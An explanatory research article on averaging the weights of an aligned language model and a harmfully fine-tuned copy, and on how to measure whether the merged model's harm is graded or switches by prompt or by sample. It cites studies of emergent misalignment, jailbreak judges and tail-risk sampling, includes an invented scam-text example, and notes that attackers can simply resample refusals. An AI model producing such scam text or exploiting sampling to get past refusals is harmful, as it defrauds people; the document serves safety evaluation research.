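# Whether weight-interpolated language models blend dispositions or switch between them

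## Weight interpolation and the question it raises

Weight interpolation makes a new neural network by averaging the weights of two existing ones. It is common practice with language models, where it is usually called model merging, because it combines trained models with very little computation. If one model is a chatbot trained to be safe and the other is a copy of it later trained to be harmful, their average is normally a working chatbot whose behaviour falls somewhere between theirs. It is not obvious whether the averaged model would be mildly harmful in every response, or completely safe in some responses and as bad as the harmful model in others.

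### Weights, fine-tuning and the formula

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the response is complete. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can get different responses. The model's disposition towards a prompt is the full set of possible responses, each with its probability.

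The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies and adds to turn the text into probabilities. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Two models with the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order) differ only in their weights.

Developers pre-train a language model by starting from random weights and adjusting them over trillions of tokens of text to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on far less text, chosen for a purpose. Fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones produces a model that is aligned, in the modest sense used in this literature. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo this and produce a harmful model derived from the same pre-trained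 model.

Interpolating between the two means computing

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_aligned + αθ_harmful

where θ stands for the full list of weights and α, the mixing weight, is the harmful model's share. The rule applies to each weight separately. If some weight is 0.20 in the aligned model and 0.26 in the harmful one, it is 0.23 at α = 0.5, in what one can call the midpoint model. At α = 0 the formula returns the aligned endpoint and at α = 1 the harmful one. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either parent. In this it differs from an ensemble, which runs both parents and combines their outputs, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out.

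### Why the average works at all

On the face of it, interpolating between the weights of two working models shouldn't produce another working model. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the resulting network returns zero for every input.

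Whether real networks fail in this way depends largely on how much training they share. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for some number of steps, copied them, and finished training the two copies on differently shuffled data. They measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the copies. When they made the copies before any training, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing for every network but the smallest. When they made the copies after 3% of training for a small network (ResNet-20), or 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50), the rise almost disappeared. They called this second condition, in which a straight line of low loss or error joins the two models, linear mode connectivity.

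The loss barrier is the height of the bump on the line, and definitions of it vary. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean loss of the two endpoints from the highest loss on the line; Song and Zheng subtract the higher endpoint loss. The two definitions give nearly the same result for two equally good classifiers, but not for an aligned and a harmful model. Suppose the test text consists of polite refusals, on which the aligned model has a loss of 1 and the harmful one a loss of 3, and the loss rises steadily between them. The first definition gives a barrier of 1 and the second a barrier of 0. Under either definition, a low barrier means only that the interpolated models remain competent at predicting the test text. Loss is an average over many tokens, so a smooth curve is compatible with both blended behaviour and switching.

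Shared ancestry helps for two reasons. First, fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so models fine-tuned from the same ancestor tend to stay close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for smooth loss functions, which says that the midpoint's loss exceeds the average of its parents' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Second, the models' hidden units correspond. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so unit 17 of a layer may compute quite different things in two networks trained from separate random starts. Averaging its weights would then mix unrelated values. Fine-tuned copies of one model keep that model's ordering, which avoids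 this mismatch.

Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large once on positive and once on negative film reviews and interpolated between the results. From the negative model to the positive one, the generated text became steadily more positive, while its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, here measured by a larger model) stayed level. They then interpolated between two unrelated models with the same architecture: DistilGPT-2, an existing small model, and GPT-C4, which they trained from scratch on web text. Every model in between failed at basic language tasks. Grammar scores peaked at the two ends, and wherever perplexity was low, the variety of word sequences had dropped sharply.

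Since 2022, researchers have learned to repair much of the damage. They reorder or rotate a network's internal coordinates, without changing its outputs, so that the two networks' parts match, and then average the weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, did this for pairs of small transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both networks instead of one and applied the method to much larger models.

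| Separately trained pair | Barrier, plain averaging | Barrier, after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 0.23 |

If the losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, a barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77 and one of 0.41 by about 1.5. The two GPT-2 models were trained on the same text, so different data cannot fully explain the failure in 2022. Much of it came from mismatched coordinates. Matching doesn't always work this well, though. Li and Shen found a low barrier for Pythia even at 6.9 billion weights, but a much higher one for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size.

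An aligned model and its harmful fine-tune need no matching, but a common ancestor doesn't guarantee low loss on the line between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their random seed. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies fell into clusters, with low loss on the lines between copies in the same cluster and barriers between clusters. Copies in one cluster treated sentences as unordered bags of words, while those in the other relied on syntax. The seed also set the starting weights of a new output layer, so the copies did not start out completely identical. Still, the finding raises the concern that a barrier could separate an aligned model from a harmful one, since they also descend from one ancestor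 and behave differently.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, give an account that fits both kinds of result. Pre-training creates a basin, a broad region of weights within which the model keeps its basic abilities, and later fine-tuning forms basins for specific abilities such as safety or mathematics. A midpoint model could therefore lie outside the safety basin and still write fluent English. But they also found that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly the worst possible directions and degrades abilities fast. If one endpoint is harmful, an experimenter should therefore check that the midpoint model is fluent before interpreting what it writes.

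### Who merges models, and why

Most merging is done to improve capability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training five specialists from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and merging them into a single model of 375 billion weights. The specialists covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains, though the method was more elaborate than plain averaging. Cohere used plain averaging for *Command A* (2025) after finding that more complex methods gave no significant improvement. Giving a specialist a larger share of the average usually improved the model in that specialist's field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict.

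A model whose weights are halfway between those of two others also doesn't have to score halfway between them. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) gives results for four specialists and their average. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the average scored 67.58 and the best specialist 67.04. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average scored 76.82 and two specialists beat it, the better of them with 78.47. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) is closer to the present case because it interpolates between a model and its own fine-tune, here a customer-support specialist. Across five models and a set of public tasks, raising the specialist's share from 0.3 to 0.5 added 7.4 points on the specialist's own task and lowered scores on other tasks by 2.1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 added only 1.0 point on the specialist's task and lowered the other scores by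 a further 4.2.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) bears directly on whether interpolated models blend or switch. It describes averaging the weights of two versions of the language model A.X K1, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers at once. It reports that the merged model performed reasonably but could suffer from "mode confusion", for instance by opening a block of reasoning and never closing it, which fits neither parent model's way of responding.

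The second common purpose of weight interpolation is to restore safety. Companies fine-tune aligned models for their own uses, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reviews evidence that even harmless training data can erode refusals, while a small amount of adversarial data can sharply reduce safety. It proposes editing the weights directly to add back the internal direction that the original model used for refusing. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler remedy, averaging, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned three aligned models on reasoning, medical dialogue, programming and tool use, then interpolated each result with the model it came from. Fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful instructions that got a harmful response, and merging often brought that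 share back close to its original level with no loss on the new task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the layers in which safety has degraded.

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data, so they interpolated between a safe model and a somewhat less safe one. They describe three earlier projects that fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful data so that they could subtract one set of weights from the other. The result is a "safety vector", a direction in which to shift other models' weights. The reason to build a half-harmful assistant is to learn how behaviour changes as the weights move, much as Rofin and colleagues did with film reviews.

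### One prompt at the midpoint

A user might type, "Write a text message that looks as if it comes from my grandmother's bank and gets her to send me her PIN." The aligned model declines and perhaps offers advice on protecting her from fraud. The harmful model writes the message.

In the graded pattern, every response from the midpoint model is moderately harmful. It might warn that this is fraud and then describe in general terms what such messages tend to contain, without writing one, and it would respond similarly if asked again. In a switch by sample, ten attempts might instead produce five flat refusals and five finished messages, each of them what one parent or the other would have written. In a switch by prompt, the model could always refuse this request and always comply fully with some other request. Mixtures of these patterns are also possible. The difference affects how one should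 describe the merged network, because a model that alternates between its parents' responses looks much more like two agents taking turns than a model that always gives intermediate responses does.

Most experiments report the harm rate, the share of responses that a judge (usually another model) labels harmful. Say a tester sends the midpoint model 1,000 harmful requests, collects one response to each, and finds 500 harmful. If p is the chance that a given request gets a harmful response, the harm rate estimates the average of p over all the requests. That average is one half whether p is 0 for half the requests and 1 for the rest, or 0.5 for every request. With only one response per request, the tester can't tell these two cases apart.

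The graded pattern can produce the same harm rate, because the rate depends on a cut-off. Suppose the judge scores harm from 0 to 100 and every response lands between 45 and 55. A cut-off at 50 may label about half of them harmful, while a cut-off at 60 labels none. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its main evaluation with cut-offs from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed with the cut-off, but the comparison between models before and after fine-tuning came out the same way each time. Such rates are adequate for ranking models but a poor guide to what individual responses look like. The classifier that Farn and colleagues used had the same drawback, because it returned little more than "harmful" or "safe", with no measure of severity.

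Averaging a finer score does not by itself distinguish blending from switching. Rofin and colleagues scored sentiment as 0 for negative, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for positive, weighted these values by a classifier's confidence in each label to get a score for each text, and reported the mean. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that writes lukewarm reviews or from one that writes equal numbers of very positive and very negative reviews.

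## Patterns of behaviour that give the same average harm

### Five patterns

Suppose a judge scores every response from 0 (no harm) to 100 (doing everything a harmful prompt asks). The aligned endpoint scores close to 0 on every prompt, and the harmful endpoint scores close to 100. A midpoint model that averages 50 could show the graded pattern, either kind of switch, one of two other patterns, or a combination of these five. The examples below are invented, and most respond to the request for a fake message from the grandmother's bank.

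| Pattern | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | Every response to every prompt scores near the middle | "That would be fraud, so I won't write it. Such messages usually invent a problem with the account and press for a quick reply." |
| Switch by prompt | Some prompts always get responses near 0 and the others always get responses near 100 | To this request, always: "I can't help you take her money." To a request for a fake invoice, always a finished invoice. |
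| Switch by sample | The same prompt gets a response near 0 on some draws and near 100 on others | One draw: "I can't help you take her money." The next: "Sunrise Bank: your card is locked. Reply with your PIN." |
| Mixture inside one response | A single response begins as the aligned endpoint would and ends as the harmful one would | "I can't help you take her money. Sunrise Bank: your card is locked. Reply with your PIN." |
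| Behaviour neither endpoint shows | Both endpoints would almost never give the response, and its content is not a halfway version of theirs | "Your grandmother is the bank of the PIN of the bank of the PIN." |

Neither endpoint would write the graded response either, but its content and harm lie between theirs. The last pattern covers broken text, such as the unclosed blocks of reasoning from the merged A.X K1 model, and fluent but unexpected responses, such as a threat to report the user to the bank. A judge might give such responses almost any score.

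A response that mixes refusal and compliance is also hard to score. A refusal followed by a finished scam message is as useful to a fraudster as the message alone, so it arguably deserves a harm score of 100. A judge that gives some weight to the refusal might score it 50, which would make the response look only moderately harmful.

### Telling the switches apart by their variance

Take 100 prompts, 20 responses to each, and a judge that labels every response harmful or safe. Of the 2,000 responses, half are harmful. Write pᵢ for the probability that prompt i gets a harmful response, and count a harmful label as 1 and a safe one as 0. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a label into two parts:

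Var(label) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The first part measures how much the prompts differ. The second measures how unpredictable the responses to a single prompt are, averaged over the prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this formula to tests of language models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. A label that is harmful half the time has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under every pattern, so the patterns differ only in how this total is split between the two parts.

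A tester can't see pᵢ directly, only the share of the 20 responses that were harmful. Averaging 20 independent responses divides the second part by 20:

Var(observed harm rate of a prompt) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/20

In a pure switch by prompt, pᵢ is 1 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest. The first part is 0.25 and the second is zero, so the observed rates have a variance of 0.25. If every response is a coin toss, pᵢ is 0.5 for every prompt. The first part is zero and the second is 0.25, so the observed rates have a variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125. With a pure switch, every prompt gets either 0 or 20 harmful responses. With coin tosses, about 96 of the 100 prompts get between 6 and 14, and a given prompt would get 20 safe responses only about once in a million tries. With a single response per prompt, the divisor is 1 and the formula gives 0.25 in both cases.

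The intraclass correlation, ρ, puts the split into one number. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)])

For harmful-or-safe labels, ρ is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. It is 1 for a pure switch by prompt and 0 if every prompt has a 50% chance of a harmful response. Miller calculates an intermediate case in which the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then Var(pᵢ) is 1/12, the second part is 1/6 and ρ is 1/3. But ρ would also be 1/3 if two thirds of the prompts had a 50% chance of a harmful response, a sixth always produced one and a sixth never did. Testers should therefore look at the full histogram of per-prompt rates as well as ρ.

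The correlation ρ also determines how much information the repeated responses provide. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a 2025 paper about language models that rate the same item many times, gives the effective sample size of N correlated answers as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). By that formula, 20 responses to one prompt provide as much information about the overall harm rate as 20 responses to separate prompts if ρ is 0, 2.7 if ρ is 1/3, and one if ρ is 1.

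In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran a very similar test on four ordinary aligned models with 7 to 12 billion weights each. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew responses with different labels. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial responses and 8 full ones, so a single prompt can combine the graded pattern with a switch by sample. The 20 responses came from four sampling settings, which adds some variation that a fixed setting would not have.

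### What a yes-or-no judge misses

The variance calculation can separate the two kinds of switch, but it can't identify the graded pattern, because the labels have no middle value. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges, four of which return only yes or no. Human raters had labelled some responses "partially successful", and Mu counted these as successes to compare the raters with the judges. Under that rule, a perfectly graded model has a harm rate of 100%. Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task, often uses a different rule. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a response as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Under this rule, the same graded model would have a rate of 0%.

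If the cut-off falls in the middle of the scores, the graded pattern can look like either kind of switch. With a cut-off at 50, scores that vary between 45 and 55 on every prompt produce labels that look like a switch by sample. If one prompt always scores 48 and another always scores 52, the labels look like a switch by prompt.

In Larsen's results, the share of prompts that got more than one kind of response depended on how partial responses were labelled. With three labels, the share was 24.9% on average. Counting partial help as compliance lowered it to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered it to 11.4%. So when partial help counted as refusal, over half of the prompts that had seemed unstable never moved between refusing and fully complying.

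Responses that a yes-or-no judge would label unsafe can also vary a great deal in severity. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) graded harm on four levels. They compared the company's o3 model, trained to refuse or comply outright, with GPT-5, trained to help as far as is safe. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

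A finer scale solves only part of the problem. The StrongREJECT judge scores responses from 0 to 1, and its designers introduced it because, as *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) explains, earlier automatic judges looked mostly at whether a model had refused. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives its formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2

Here refusal is 0 or 1, and the judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, which are then rescaled to 0–1. A half-helpful response with a 3 for each quality scores 0.5. But the invented graded response above contains the words "I won't write it". If the judge treats that as a refusal, the response scores 0, as does one that refuses in its first sentence and writes the scam message in its second. According to Mu, early studies searched for stock refusal phrases at the beginning of a response. This cruder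 method would count every such mixture as safe.

Behaviour that neither endpoint shows can be missing from the results. In studies of emergent misalignment, the judge usually scores coherence too, and responses below 50 are excluded so that gibberish doesn't count as misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind human-like descriptions of misaligned models, reports an experiment of this kind in which one fine-tuned model gave 150 responses to each of 8 prompts. Of these 1,200 responses, 918 passed the coherence test and 54 of those were misaligned, a rate of 5.88%. That rate excludes nearly a quarter of the responses. The filter makes sense for measuring how often a model gives harmful advice, but for a merged model the discarded responses may be the most informative ones.

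### What greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt then gets essentially the same response every time, so switching between samples can't appear. Greedy decoding is the usual setting in research on resistance to attacks, according to *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers test model safety.

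Greedy decoding can also turn a switch by sample into an apparent switch by prompt. Miller's example is a true-or-false test in which the model answers with one token and the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and the rest down to 0. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4 and raises the intraclass correlation from 1/3 to 1. It can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, their mean is 2/3, but the greedy score is 3/4.

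This rounding could be badly misleading on a path between two models. Suppose the first token determines whether a response is a refusal, and the chance of a harmful response on every prompt equals the mixing weight α. Greedy testing would find no harmful responses at α = 0.49 and only harmful responses at α = 0.51. A tester would report a sudden switch, although the chance of harm had risen by only 0.02.

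In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a single greedy response can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five aligned models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the requests and at least one harmful sampled response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of this increase could be judging error. If a judge mislabels one safe response in 10,000 on average, a request that gets 10,000 safe responses has a 63% chance of having at least one labelled harmful. Beyer and colleagues raise the same concern about any test that allows many attempts.

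Random sampling needs its own check, because inconsistency in the judge looks just like a switch by sample. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored the same responses 50 times, and on average 44.7% of the variance in their scores came from the judges' own randomness. That share was larger because the responses were fairly close in quality. Larsen's judge changed its label on identical text for 1 of 643 prompts with one model and 9 of 154 with another. A tester can measure this inconsistency by submitting some responses to the judge twice.

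### What an average score misses

As with the film reviews, a mean harm score of 50 can come from an even split between 0 and 100. The standard deviation is 50 for such a split and 0 if every response scores the same, so reporting it with the mean removes much of the ambiguity. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports both for individual questions. A model fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 77.78 out of 100 for harmlessness when asked about its wish, with a standard deviation of 32.26. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 42, which would require every response to score 0 or 100. The responses must therefore have varied widely, and few can have resembled the average.

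Researchers who only want to know whether training made a model worse have little reason to look beyond the average score. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared models trained on insecure code with counterparts trained on secure code, using 240 prompts and three responses to each. They tested for misalignment once with the mean score and once with the share of responses below a cut-off. The two methods agreed in all 23 comparisons, though neither shows which pattern of behaviour produced a difference.

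If the tester pools all the prompts, even the full distribution of scores can't distinguish a switch by prompt from a switch by sample, since both produce clusters near 0 and 100. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, dealt with a similar problem by asking each question ten times. They had models answer a moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the share of answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. As they point out, such extreme answers could still be perfectly repeatable. The repeated questions showed that answers became less repeatable, but jumps of four points or more occurred for only 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and question. The rarity of these jumps might suggest something closer to a switch by prompt, but they sampled at a temperature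 of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and would hide much of any switch by sample.

### An experiment that would decide

An experiment that separates all five patterns needs several mixing weights, many prompts, repeated responses at the sampling settings that users would get, and a judge that gives graded scores. It must also test both endpoints on the same prompts. A tester can then distinguish the graded pattern from the two switches by applying the law of total variance to the harm scores themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of 50, the total variance can't exceed 50² = 2,500.

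| Pattern | Variance between prompts at α = 0.5 | Variance within a prompt at α = 0.5 | Change as α rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Near 0 | Near 0 | Every response becomes somewhat more harmful |
| Switch by prompt | Near 2,500 | Near 0 | More prompts go from always safe to always harmful |
| Switch by sample | Near 0 | Near 2,500 | Each prompt gets harmful responses more often |

Finding the remaining two patterns requires reading the responses more closely. A judge could detect mixtures inside one response by scoring its opening and the rest separately. The tester should also keep incoherent responses and count them at each mixing weight, to detect behaviour that neither endpoint shows.

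Testers need to try several mixing weights because the two kinds of switch may differ only in degree. If a prompt's chance of a harmful response rises from 5% to 95% between α = 0.48 and α = 0.52, the prompt will look fixed at almost any mixing weight. If the same rise is spread between α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the prompt will look random at most mixing weights. Measuring the width of this range for each prompt is more informative than testing only at the midpoint.

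Testing the endpoints matters because they may already show the pattern in question. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the model fully complied with requests about copyrighted text 45.9% of the time, and for 89.3% of those requests, fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. A merged model that gave mixed responses to those prompts might have inherited this from its aligned parent. Likewise, a model trained like GPT-5 will often answer a risky request with safe general advice, so partial help from a model merged from it would not show that merging had blended the parents' dispositions. Testing the endpoints also lets the tester pool equal numbers of responses from the two parents for each prompt and check whether the midpoint model's responses have the same distribution.

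The best judge in Mu's comparison was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in another, but it may be less accurate on merged models. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between their verdicts varied by up to 24% depending on which model had written the text. A judge that was stricter with midpoint text would distort the curve, so it's worth checking a sample of its scores at each mixing weight. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for any new attack or defence.

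The wording of a prompt can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B went from about one in eight million to 28%. If a merged model always refuses one prompt and always complies with another, a tester would need to rephrase both to learn whether the switch depends on the subject or the phrasing.

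The number of responses needed per prompt depends on the smallest probability of harm that matters. If a prompt has a 50% chance of a harmful response, ten responses are enough to show that the outcome varies, since all ten would match only about once in 500 tries. But if the chance is 5%, 20 responses will include no harmful ones 36% of the time. For rare harm, Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference in probabilities, which let them estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

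Sampling 20 responses to each of 300 prompts at each of eleven mixing weights would take 66,000 responses, which is practical, since Larsen generated 70,080. But no one appears to have published such an experiment on a path from an aligned model to a harmful one. Existing measurements along such paths mostly give one harm rate per mixing weight.

### How many prompts a safety test needs

The pattern also determines how a tester should look for harm. Suppose a merged model has a harm rate of 1%. If 1% of prompts always get a harmful response and the rest never do, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts include at least one harmful one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299. Sending the same prompts again can't reveal any more harm. If instead every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful response each time it is sent, the same formula gives the chance of at least one harmful response in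 n responses, whether they come from n prompts or from one.

| Test | Chance of meeting harm if 1% of prompts are always harmful | Chance if every prompt is harmful 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 response each | 95% | 95% |
| 30 prompts, 10 responses each | 26% | 95% |
| 8 prompts, 150 responses each | 8% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses the same design as the emergent misalignment experiment that discarded nearly a quarter of its responses. This design would be excellent at finding rare harm spread evenly over all prompts, but would usually miss harm that a few prompts always trigger. Beyer and colleagues report that safety datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. More than a third of the time, a test with 100 prompts would include none of the 1% of prompts that always trigger harm.

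Most models will fall between these extremes, with a chance of a harmful response that varies from prompt to prompt. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case. If F(τ) is the share of prompts for which that chance is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a chance above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 rephrased requests, and the estimate predicted the risk on the other 70% well.

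An attacker who gets a refusal has to find a different request or wording if the model switches by prompt, but only has to ask again if it switches by sample. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one fully compliant response, and estimated that half would produce one within about two attempts.

A tester who doesn't know the pattern and can sample only a fixed number of responses has the best chance of finding harm by using a new prompt each time. A safe response is evidence that its prompt is among the safer ones, so a second response to that prompt is, on average, less likely to be harmful than a response to a new one. But a test with one response per prompt can't show whether a harmful response would recur if a user sent the same prompt again.

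## From averaged weights to next-token probabilities

One can predict part of that experiment's result from how a language model turns weights into probabilities. This requires assuming that the model's raw outputs change at a constant rate as the weights move in a straight line from the aligned endpoint to the harmful one. If this holds, the midpoint model favours tokens to which both parents assign a reasonably high probability, rather than behaving as though it picked one parent at random. It can also refuse some prompts much more often than others.

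### When averaging weights averages the outputs

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "I" is 2 higher than that of "Sure", "I" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to come next.

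Write f(θ) for the list of logits that a model with weights θ produces after some fixed text, θ₀ for the aligned weights and θ₁ for the harmful ones. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, assume that everywhere on the line between the endpoints

f(θ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(θ₀) records how fast each logit changes as each weight moves away from its value in θ₀. Their proof puts the interpolated weights into this formula:

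f((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ − θ₀)

The last bracket simplifies to α(θ₁ − θ₀), which leaves

f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Adding and subtracting αf(θ₀) gives

(1 − α)f(θ₀) + α[f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀)]

By the assumption, the square bracket equals f(θ₁). The interpolated model's logits are therefore

(1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁)

which is the weighted average of its parents' logits.

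The assumption concerns only the straight line between the two models, so the network can be highly nonlinear in other directions. It holds exactly if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, as Wortsman and colleagues point out. Both parents then compute the same internal features, and the logits are those features multiplied by the last layer's weights. But fine-tuning usually changes every layer, and then the assumption is at best an approximation.

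### Two ways to pool probabilities

Averaging logits is different from averaging probabilities. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the aligned and harmful models give to a token. Putting the averaged logits through softmax gives

p(token) = p₀(token)^(1 − α) × p₁(token)^α / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a weighted geometric average. Statisticians who combine forecasts from several experts call it a logarithmic pool, and *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) derives the same formula for the next-token probabilities of two language models. The more familiar alternative is the linear pool, or weighted arithmetic average:

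q(token) = (1 − α)p₀(token) + αp₁(token)

Drawing a token from the linear pool is the same as choosing the harmful model with probability α and the aligned one otherwise, then drawing from the chosen model. Suppose the first token determines whether a response refuses or complies, and the aligned model almost always refuses while the harmful one almost always complies. The linear pool would then comply with probability close to α on every prompt, switching between the two models' dispositions from sample to sample.

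When the only outcomes are refusing and complying, the odds of refusing are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. Logarithmic pooling at equal weights gives the geometric mean of the parents' odds, √(o₀o₁), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out. The midpoint model's refusal log-odds, the logarithm of these pooled odds, are therefore the average of its parents' log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) likewise describes linear pooling as averaging probabilities and logarithmic pooling as averaging log-odds.

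Under logarithmic pooling, a very confident parent has more influence than an undecided one. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03, much nearer to the confident forecast than the linear pool of 0.25.

### Refusing or complying

Suppose again that the first token determines whether a model refuses. The harmful model refuses each of three harmful prompts with probability 0.03. The aligned model refuses the first with probability 0.99, the second with 0.999 and the third with 0.88.

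For the first prompt, the aligned model's odds of refusing are 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the harmful model's are 0.03/0.97 ≈ 0.031. Their geometric mean is √(99 × 0.031) ≈ 1.75, which corresponds to a probability of 1.75/2.75 ≈ 0.64. The linear pool is (0.99 + 0.03)/2 = 0.51.

| Prompt | Aligned model refuses | Harmful model refuses | Logarithmic pool at α = 0.5 | Linear pool at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
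| First | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The logarithmic pool separates the prompts more than the linear pool does. The aligned model complies with one of the first two prompts once in 100 tries and with the other once in 1,000, so the two would be hard to tell apart by testing that model. But their odds of refusal differ by a factor of ten, and the midpoint of a logarithmic pool keeps the square root of that factor, about 3.2. In the linear pool, their refusal rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

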